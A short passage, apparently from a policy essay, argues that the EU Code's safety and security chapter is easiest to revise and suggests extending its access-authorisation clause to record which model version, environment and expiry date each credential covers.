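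The EU Code would be the easiest of these texts to change. The experts who led drafting of its safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The clause on authorised people and software already requires a list of who may have access. A reviewer could extend it to cover which model version each credential opens, in which environment and until what date.
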